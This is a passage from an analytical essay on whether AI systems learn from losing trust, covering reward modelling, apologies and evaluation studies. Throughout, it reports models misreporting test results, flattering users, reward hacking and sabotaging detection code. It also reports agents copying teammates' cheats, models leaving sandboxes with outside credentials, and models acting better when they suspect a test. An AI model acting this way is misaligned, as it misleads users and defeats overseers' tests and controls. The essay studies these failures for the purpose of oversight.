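Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot's apology has no more weight than a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. They compare it with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features. Someone who apologises this way acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, identifies the moral principle they violated and feels appropriate emotions such as guilt. They also commit to reform and later show that commitment by resisting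 temptations to do the same thing again.

Few human apologies have all twelve features, so falling short of this ideal doesn't prove that a chatbot's apology is empty. Magnus and colleagues offer two further arguments. First, apologising is an act and not just a report, like an umpire's ruling, so a machine that could make assertions might still be unable to apologise. It would also need attitudes about itself, which it can't acquire merely by repeating other people's sentences about themselves. Second, an apology repairs a relationship when both sides recognise each other as moral agents and the offender can deliberately change. A chatbot tends to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless, and any later improvement doesn't come from a change of heart that the apology expressed.

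The last point matters most for learning, but it is slightly overstated. Suppose the coding assistant writes, "I'm sorry, I will run the tests before I report on them." That sentence stays in the record of the session, so it can make the assistant more likely to run the tests for the rest of that session. After the session ends, the promise normally has no effect.

Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that it can be sensible to treat a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions, because users can learn about the world from accurate ones. But users usually learn nothing by pretending that a chatbot has apologised. The researchers allow that apologies would be informative if a chatbot apologised more for serious mistakes and not at all when it had made none. A better chatbot might also credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, but only if something makes those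 errors less likely.

### Six requirements

An AI system has learned from a loss of trust only if all of the following are true:

1. The signal reaches the system.
2. The system, or whoever trains it, connects the signal with the right act.
3. The signal changes what the system is disposed to do.
4. The change persists.
5. The change extends to similar cases.
6. The change comes about because the failure mattered, and not merely because someone noticed it.

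The programmer's response may never reach the assistant, which receives no information when she quietly starts running the tests herself. An employee may notice that his manager has started checking his work and infer why, but the assistant's model has only the record its program provides. If the programmer cancels her subscription, the developer learns that it has lost a customer, but the model's weights stay the same.

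Suppose the programmer does give feedback, by marking the whole session as bad. The session may contain two hundred commands and messages, only one of which was the false report. A simple training method that applies the same score to everything the model produced would make the good repairs less likely too. Over many sessions this can average out, if false reports appear more often in sessions marked bad than in those marked good. But the fault may appear only weeks later, when customers complain, and she may then blame the repair rather than the false report. The assistant could learn to write more cautious code and still misreport its tests.

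A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, so a single good report is weak evidence that a disposition has changed. A developer could test for a change by giving the assistant the same hundred tasks before and after the correction. If it gave twenty false reports before and five after, its disposition has changed. An immediate reaction isn't enough, because a system may react in a way the reviewer didn't want. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that in February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to a software project, had it rejected and then published a personal attack on the developer who had blocked it.

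Some changes in behavior fade within minutes. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, the reminder was much less effective after three more steps of activity. The coding assistant would need to keep running the tests late in a long session, the next week, and after the developer releases a new version.

The system must also apply the lesson to the right cases. An assistant that stopped writing "all tests passed" but began to write "all checks succeeded" would have learned almost nothing. Ideally, it would also stop falsely claiming to have backed up a database or read a document. But it could apply the lesson too broadly. If it added warnings to every report, including those on tests it had run, the programmer couldn't tell which reports she needed to check.

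The requirement that the failure mattered is the hardest to test. Suppose an honest report earns a reward of 0 in training, a false report earns 1 if nobody notices, and a false report that someone notices earns −5. If evaluators notice a fraction *q* of false reports, the average reward for a false report is

(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 1 − 6*q*.

This is positive whenever *q* is below one in six. An assistant trained only to maximise this reward would do best to report honestly where checks are common and falsely where they are rare. It would have learned from people noticing its failures. If it had learned from the harm those failures caused, it would report honestly even when nobody was likely to check.

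The failure can matter to the system itself or to the people it affected. Butlin and Viebahn require the first, because they say that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The second is more useful to the programmer. She needs an assistant whose reports stay accurate because her customers depend on them, and such an assistant could have no interest in its own reputation. Whether it would also have to care about the customers depends, again, on what caring is.

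### Three routes by which an evaluation can reach a model

An evaluation can reach a model as text in the conversation, through stored memory or through retraining. Each route changes something different.

| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Where it has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | The record from which the model computes its next output | Until the session ends or the program drops the text | That session |
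| Stored memory | Notes that the program adds to later records | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Later sessions of the same user or team |
| Retraining | The model's weights | Until further training alters them or the developer replaces the model | Every session with the new version |

Text in the conversation is the fastest way to tell an AI system that it has lost someone's trust. If the programmer writes that the assistant never ran the tests, its next output can take her message into account. Unlike a rating button, text also lets her say what the assistant did wrong and why it mattered. But long sessions produce more text than a model can process at once, so the surrounding program may cut or summarise the older parts, possibly including her explanation.

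The assistant's program creates a memory by saving a note, such as "run the tests before reporting on them", and inserting it into later sessions. The assistant, which consists of the model and the program, then behaves differently, as a forgetful person does with a notebook. The model's weights stay the same, so the model alone has arguably learned nothing. The note only works if the program retrieves it. A program that selects notes by their similarity to the current task might leave out a note about tests when the assistant is about to report on a backup. Magnus and colleagues observed in 2025 that free versions of chatbots lacked such memory, that people may switch it off for privacy, and that users may not know whether they have it.

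Retraining is the only one of the three that can change what the model does for people who never complained. It is also the slowest, because the developer has to collect evaluations, choose which to use, train a new version and release it. It is the least personal because the developer may use the programmer's complaint as one example among a great many, or not at all.

### How training turns preferences into weights

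A common way to train a model on people's judgements has two stages. In the first, evaluators compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which output they will prefer. The reward model gives each output a score, *r*. For two outputs *a* and *b*, it predicts

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, their difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5. As *a*'s lead grows, the probability approaches 1. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

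Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted the evaluators' choices. For a comparison in which the evaluator preferred *a*, it is

loss = −ln P(*a* preferred to *b*).

The loss is close to 0 if the reward model gave the right answer a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose the assistant can end a session with an honest report, "I have not run the tests", or a false one, "All tests passed". The reward model currently scores the honest report 1 and the false one 2, which implies a probability of sigmoid(1 − 2), or about 0.27, that an evaluator will prefer the honest report. An evaluator who can see that the tests never ran prefers the honest report, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.

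The gradient measures how the loss changes as the scores change. Here, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − P, or 0.73, as the honest report's score rises relative to the false report's. With a step size of 1, the training algorithm raises the difference between the two scores by 0.73, from −1 to −0.27. The predicted probability that an evaluator will prefer the honest report is now sigmoid(−0.27), or 0.43. The reward model still scores the false report higher, but only slightly. A second comparison with the same result would raise the probability to 0.57, and a third to 0.67. Each step is smaller than the last because the prediction error has shrunk.

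A real reward model uses the same very large set of weights to score every output. A step that raises the score of this honest report will therefore also change the scores of reports on other tests, and perhaps on backups. A lesson can extend in this way to cases that no evaluator has seen, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will extend to the right ones.

In the second stage, the developer uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights to increase

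average reward − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of ln(*p*<sub>new</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>), where *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>original</sub> are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an output. β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that evaluators compared. Without it, the new model might learn to produce strange outputs that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

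If training finds the best possible balance, each output's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). Suppose the original model gives a false report in 20% of sessions like the programmer's and an honest one in the rest. The share of false reports after training then depends on β and on which report scores higher.

| β | False reports if the false report scores 1 point higher | False reports if the honest report scores 1 point higher |
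|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.2% |

A heavy penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but also the benefit of a good one. With β at 1, the new model still gives a false report in one session out of twelve, even though the reward model scores honest reports higher.

The result therefore depends on which report the evaluators prefer, and they can judge only what they see. Suppose they see the assistant's final message but not the record of its commands. The false report, "All tests passed", makes the job look finished, while the honest one, "I have not run the tests", makes it look unfinished. If an evaluator prefers the false report, the same formula and step size widen its lead from 1 point to 1.27, and the predicted probability that an evaluator will prefer the honest report falls from 0.27 to 0.22. The reward model has correctly become better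 at predicting what evaluators approve of, even though what they approve of here is false.

When evaluators disagree, the gap between the reward model's scores depends on how they split. If a fraction *q* prefer the honest report, the loss is lowest when that report scores ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) points higher than the other. If 30% prefer it, it scores 0.85 points lower. If the developer showed everyone the record of commands and 95% then preferred the honest report, it would score 2.94 points higher. Showing evaluators the record would help far more than collecting more judgements from people who can't see it. A developer could also have a program check whether the assistant ran the tests, although the assistant might then learn to run a test that checks nothing.

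### Reward and communication

Preference training treats an evaluation as evidence about a score, then treats that score as something to maximise. People who praise or scold usually intend something else. In experiments published in 2019 as *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. One tries to collect as much reward as possible, now and later. The other treats each reward or punishment as a message and infers from it what the teacher wants. This second learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the target behaviour, so the probability of each possible target is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the teacher's responses would be if that were her target.

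Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house. Fido learns the route if he takes the biscuits as messages, but if he only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth for ever. Suppose he is one step from the door, each biscuit is worth 1, and each step of delay cuts a biscuit's value by 10%. Going in earns him 1, and then the biscuits stop. Repeatedly stepping back and then forward is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

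To find out whether people avoid these loops, Ho and colleagues asked participants to train 24 virtual dogs, each of which made a single move. Participants responded to each move on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 whose answers counted, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop a reward-seeking dog could exploit. In a second experiment, one group could give only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and another could give only praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created loops, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

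People didn't correct the problem quickly when they trained one dog over several days either. In one version, the dog performed perfectly for a week, and participants were still rewarding it for steps along the way. But their rewards shrank, and the one loop the researchers tested at the end no longer gave a clear net gain.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate. But the participants didn't all send the same message. In the first experiment, 15 of them rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The results are better evidence that people neglect incentives than that a learner could easily infer their intentions. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that conveys a message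 but takes nothing from its target to work as well as one that imposes a loss. A programmer who tells her assistant off may be relying on the same expectation.

Feedback about trust could easily create a loop of this kind. Suppose users give the assistant −1 when they catch a false report and +2 when it admits the mistake and runs the tests. They want to show that honesty is welcome, even when it is late. But each false report followed by a confession earns a net +1, and if an accurate report earns nothing because users take it for granted, an assistant that maximised reward would make false reports so that it could confess to them. Designers can prevent this by making the penalty for losing trust at least as large as the reward for regaining it. They could also try to build a system that responds to what the feedback means. A language model can do this to some extent when the feedback is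 text in the conversation, but a comparison between two outputs shows only which one the evaluator preferred, not why.

### Rewarding a system for being worthy of trust

Pepijn Al doubts that current AI systems respond to trust. In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) proposes building systems that do. Chen starts from Philip Pettit's observation that people want others to think well of them. If you trust someone, you offer them your good opinion. They can dependably keep it only by doing what you are counting on them to do, so a self-interested desire for your good opinion can make them reliable.

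Chen suggests that designers could give a machine something like this desire by including other people's esteem in its reward. In Chen's example, an AI system scores applicants for credit. Lenders, economists and government agencies rate the system, much as customers rate restaurants, and ratings from highly esteemed people could count for more. The system then learns to act in ways that keep its ratings high. Alternatively, it could observe a trustworthy human who scores credit applications, infer the person's apparent aim and adopt it. This method depends less on ratings, but several aims could usually explain the same conduct.

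The proposal would give the assistant or the credit scorer a steady signal that can change its dispositions, but it is much less certain that the signal would pick out the right acts. A lender learns which borrowers failed to repay but never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a system that wrongly rejected many people might keep an excellent rating. Chen's list of raters also leaves out applicants, who have the most to lose from a wrong score. Chen concedes that a system might get the reward without earning it, but replies that this problem affects all AI research and is no reason to ignore the idea. That is fair, but the problem is worse here than in many other cases because esteem depends on what people notice.

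The proposal also falls short of Chen's own definition. Chen defines responsiveness to trust as treating the fact that someone is counting on you as a reason to do what they expect. This requires being conscious that they are counting on you. Chen argues that a credit-scoring system could have internal states that are about borrowers and bank statements, but having such states is not the same as being conscious of anything, and a system could raise its ratings without representing anyone's trust.

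### A judge that gives reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object to putting morality into the reward, because designers would have to express the moral quality of every action as a number, and the system could not justify what it did. They propose instead to add a "moral judge", a person or a program that responds to a wrong action by telling the agent what it was obliged to do and why.

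Their example is an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. It can push people off the bridge by walking into them, and it can pull people out of the water. Suppose it has learned two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

When one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge on the way to them, the agent can't follow both rules. It hasn't ranked them, so it picks one at random, which leads it to wait. The judge then reports that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent checks that it has a rule linking that reason to that obligation, and would add one if it were missing. It then ranks this rule above the one it followed. The next time it faces the same conflict, a filter that Baum and colleagues call a shield blocks every action incompatible with the rescue.

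In the coding assistant's case, the judge might report that the assistant should have run the tests before reporting on them, because the programmer was going to rely on the result. This message identifies the act, and the new rule persists and extends to every situation where the same reason is present. Because the rule depends on the programmer's reliance rather than the chance of a check, it applies even when nobody is watching. This comes closer than a reward does to making the assistant learn from a failure because the failure mattered. Butlin and Viebahn could still reply that nothing is at stake for the assistant itself, which updates its list of rules much as the thermometer recalibrates.

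Baum and colleagues left testing their design to future work, and the design would be hard to transfer to a language model. It gives the agent a list of the morally relevant facts in each situation and specifies in advance which moves would begin a rescue. A coding assistant would have to work out from an ordinary conversation that someone was going to rely on its report. The design also has no method yet for handling judges who contradict themselves.

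With this method of updating, the agent could also learn more than the judge intended. It ranks the corrected rule above every rule it was following at the time, including those that had nothing to do with the mistake. If the assistant had also been following a rule against deleting users' files, it would now rank running the tests above that rule, and would run a test even if doing so deleted a file. The judge also has to know what happened, because a judge who saw only the final message "All tests passed" would find nothing to correct.

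## What have AI systems learned from being evaluated?

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to please the user.

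OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, some based on whether an answer is correct or safe and others on whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a sensible extra signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering reply scores higher overall when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, or when *w* is above one third. At a weight of 30%, the candid reply leads by 0.1 points. At 40%, it trails by 0.2, so training favours flattery.

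OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on standard test questions, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the new training signal did. If people reward flattery when they rate answers for training, they will probably do the same in a trial.

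OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The faulty model learned nothing from its failure, because OpenAI replaced it. The company did learn from the failure, and it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

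OpenAI called its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy an early assessment and published no measurements with it. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse. To measure the ratings' effect, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the ratings and one without. The case is good evidence that a model can please its evaluators and still miss the purpose of the evaluation, but it doesn't establish which signal made GPT-4o sycophantic.

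### When learning to cheat spreads

GPT-4o's fault was close to what its raters had rewarded. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a model that learned much more than it seemed to be rewarded for. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew were open to those cheats. The model was rewarded if the tests passed, whether or not its code worked.

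As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misconduct, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide malicious aims behind an acceptable answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

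After further training on human preferences in ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the spread of misconduct further, as did preventing the model from cheating. The most surprising remedy, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

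The model received the same reward for the same cheats with or without this instruction, so the reward alone can't explain what it learned. What a model learns apparently depends on whether the rewarded act counts as breaking a rule. A model rewarded for forbidden cheating becomes more like an agent that breaks rules in general, while a model rewarded for permitted cheating learns mostly to cheat on those tests. Ho and colleagues found that people use rewards to communicate with a learner. The cheating results suggest that rewards can work somewhat like messages to a language model, even when its developers only meant to raise a score.

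The researchers supplied descriptions of the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so their results show that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Inoculation also doesn't reduce the cheating itself. A coding assistant trained this way might be less likely to sabotage a project, but it could still tell the programmer that tests had passed when it never ran them.

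### Training models to confess

The programmer could at least check less often if the assistant reliably admitted its failures when she asked. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train for this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After a version of GPT-5 answered a prompt, they asked it for a second report, called a confession, in which it had to list the instructions that applied to its answer and say whether it had followed each one. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and nothing the model confessed could lower its reward for the original answer.

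Keeping the two rewards separate prevents an assistant from gaining extra reward by making false reports and then admitting them. A model that did the work properly and truthfully says so gets the same reward for its confession as a model that cheated and admits it. Admitting to cheating also doesn't reduce a model's reward.

The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Whether this is a good result depends on how often it misbehaved. If it did so in 20% of cases, it concealed or missed 22% of its failures, but if it did so in 60%, it concealed or missed only about 7%. The model often confessed honestly even before it was trained to, and training improved this only modestly. In many of the cases where it didn't confess, the model seemed not to have realised that it had failed.

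This is mixed evidence of answerability. A model that confesses can answer when someone asks what it did. But training rewards it for accurately reporting which instructions it broke, and it can do that without understanding why breaking them mattered to anyone. It can also confess to the same failure repeatedly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) refers to users' stories of coding agents that cheat, apologise when caught and go straight back to cheating.

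A confession could still help the programmer more than an apology, because if the assistant wrote "All tests passed" in its main report and then admitted that it hadn't run them, she would know which report to check. But training can reward honest confessions only if whoever judges them can tell whether the tests ran.

### Copying a cheat that someone else has rejected

People also learn from how others are judged. An employee who sees a colleague reprimanded for faking a result will usually take it as a warning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether AI agents do the same. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a language model. The main experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

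Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which a program could pass only by giving a wrong answer. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer. It could instead honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

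Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that a submission counted as accepted if its code passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record but not the sentence. The rule against cheating was the same in both groups, so learning how the scoring worked was enough to lead many agents to cheat.

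When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat but changed how the record described it. In one version, Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before other agents saw it, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) still went on to cheat. That is about five times the rate among agents working alone, although the two figures come from different experiments.

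Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, because it shows what the team tolerates. They often gave this reason, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The record also shows agents how to pass, since every honest program failed and the cheat passed. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method, which would explain why rejection helped somewhat but not enough. Both explanations are probably partly right, because agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones.

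Explaining the problem worked better than rejecting the cheat, provided the explanation came in time. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. A note in the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in one model and from 61% to 32% in another, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna.

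The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. With no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, against 32% of those that had seen none. The gap mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

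Not every model copied the cheats, and Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, reported the faulty test every time. Anthropic's training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one of the company's models, so it is too early to say. In a 2026 study that Vaid discusses, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

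Vaid used released models with fixed weights, so these experiments show how agents respond to an evaluation they read as text, not what would happen if a developer trained a model on thousands of rejected cheats. The agents also received no penalties themselves and could learn only from a teammate's. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem that no honest program could pass, which is an unusually strong temptation to cheat. Within those limits, the results are discouraging for the programmer. If she rejects a false test report and continues the same session, the record keeps both her rejection and the example of a report written without running any tests. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from a shared record works better than labelling them.

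### Did Mythos 5.2 learn to stay in its sandbox?

Anthropic's newer models seem to be an example of successful learning. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks a program can reach. According to the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the break-ins at real organisations.

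But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's conduct outside tests harder to predict. Models' awareness of being tested is a general problem, and OpenAI writes that it has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

#### How often the model suspects a test

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal states as well as in what it writes. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each session, and another model scores the session from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's sessions scored that high, compared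 with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, got a much higher figure with a looser measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

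Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the model suspects a test, but not how much this changes its behavior or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks that nobody real can get hurt. The latter may have happened in the break-ins that Anthropic assessed.

The older figure is not a clean baseline either, because some of Mythos 5's 39% may come from scenarios that it took for harmless exercises. Anthropic described the model's evaluation awareness as significant and not always put into words. Ignorance of the rules is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal states in tests indicated that it was aware of overstepping when it did something reckless for a user.

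#### Explanations of the fall

At least five explanations fit the fall from 39% to 3.1%, and more than one may be true. Each predicts a different result if Anthropic changes the test.

| Explanation | What would happen if it were true |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 respects the limits that people set | The rate would stay low when the model believes the scenario is real, and also for limits unlike a sandbox |
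| It behaves better when it suspects a test | The rate would rise when the model believes the scenario is real |
| It learned a narrow rule about sandboxes | The rate would stay low for sandboxes, but the model would overstep other limits |
| It is more capable and has less need of outside files | The rate would rise on tasks that it can't complete inside the sandbox |
| Its misconduct now takes forms that the test doesn't count | The measured rate would stay low, but people who read the full records would find more |

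The most important evidence is how the model behaves in the same scenarios when it doesn't believe it is being tested. If it stays inside the sandbox, Anthropic has probably changed something that will carry over to real use. If the rate at which it leaves the sandbox climbs back towards 39%, the model has mainly learned to recognise tests.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the whole fall. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test and otherwise behaves exactly as Mythos 5 did. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, its overall rate is

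39% × (1 − *s*).

This equals 3.1% when *s* is about 92%. If the model suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, as in Anthropic's audits, the rate would be 22%, and suspicion would explain less than half of the fall. At 96%, AISI's figure, the rate would be 1.6%, so suspicion could explain the whole fall. Neither figure comes from the sandbox test, and they don't measure the same thing, since a model can consider whether it is in a test without acting on the thought. The calculation also assumes that suspicion is equally common in all scenarios. If the most tempting scenarios look most like tests, a smaller overall share would be enough to explain the fall.

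The result for Opus 5.5 suggests that suspicion isn't the whole explanation. Help Net Security reports that the model's rate in the same sandbox test was 3.3%, almost as low as Mythos 5.2's, even though evaluation awareness affected Opus 5.5's choices less often in Anthropic's audits. But 36% is still a large share, and the two models may have improved for different reasons.

#### Changing what the model believes

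*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports something close to the separating experiment, run on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

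| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but a large difference to Fable 5.2, as one would expect if the newer model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than the older model. This may reflect a real improvement, but the environment was such an obvious trap that Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test anyway.

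A more charitable reading is that the line may have changed the model's idea of what people wanted from it. The line described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which implies that a high score on the task isn't the point. A conscientious contractor who learned this might drop a shortcut and still be just as honest when nobody is watching. A better experiment would change only whether the scenario seems real, not what the model thinks people want. Peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiments took only a couple of days and used a single environment and a change that had looked especially informative in earlier work.

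Other results from peralice make it less likely that Fable 5.2 has learned to be honest in general. On a wider set of such environments, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and on most of them it hardly cheated at all. The model's explanations sounded so honest that peralice at first thought even the few cases marked as cheating were grader errors, but a closer look showed that it had misdescribed its solutions in ways that mattered. It also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. Peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. It therefore seems more likely that the model avoids traps than that it has given up cheating.

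Researchers can also interfere with a model's internal states. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on an unnamed model. Anthropic inhibited an internal pattern associated with being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misconduct increased moderately. Because the instructions stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that evaluation awareness can make a model look better than it is. The evidence is not conclusive, since inhibiting one pattern may also disturb others. We also cannot infer much about Mythos 5.2 from the size of the effect in one model.

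There is less evidence on the remaining explanations. Mythos 5.2 may use outside files less because it can finish more tasks without them, and the incentive to cheat is greatest when a task can't be done honestly. In a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Some misconduct may also go uncounted. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases, and earlier research that Vaid cites found that penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it.

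#### Evidence from real use

The simplest way around evaluation awareness is to study what models do in real work. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own work. A language model followed detailed written rules to check each session for overselling, which means making the work seem more complete or better checked than it was, and for agents weakening the review of their work without permission.

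One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted a test it couldn't convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then announced that the tests were converted. This closely resembles the false report the programmer received. In the public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe cases of weakened review. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and zero.

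These rates are low, but coding agents now do so much work that even 1.8% of sessions would mean many misleading reports. The gap between the two collections also shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what. The study can't rank models, because people used different models for different work. It appeared three months before Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic or an outside evaluator could apply the same method to the sandbox question by comparing how often Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 overstep their permissions on similar real tasks. In the meantime, Anthropic could report the sandbox results separately for scenarios where neither the model's writing nor its internal states showed any suspicion of a test. A rate near 3% in those scenarios would be good evidence that Mythos 5.2 has learned to respect a sandbox's limits. Some suspicion might still go undetected, since Anthropic's *Risk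 Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

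## Can people fairly be made answerable for what an AI system learns?

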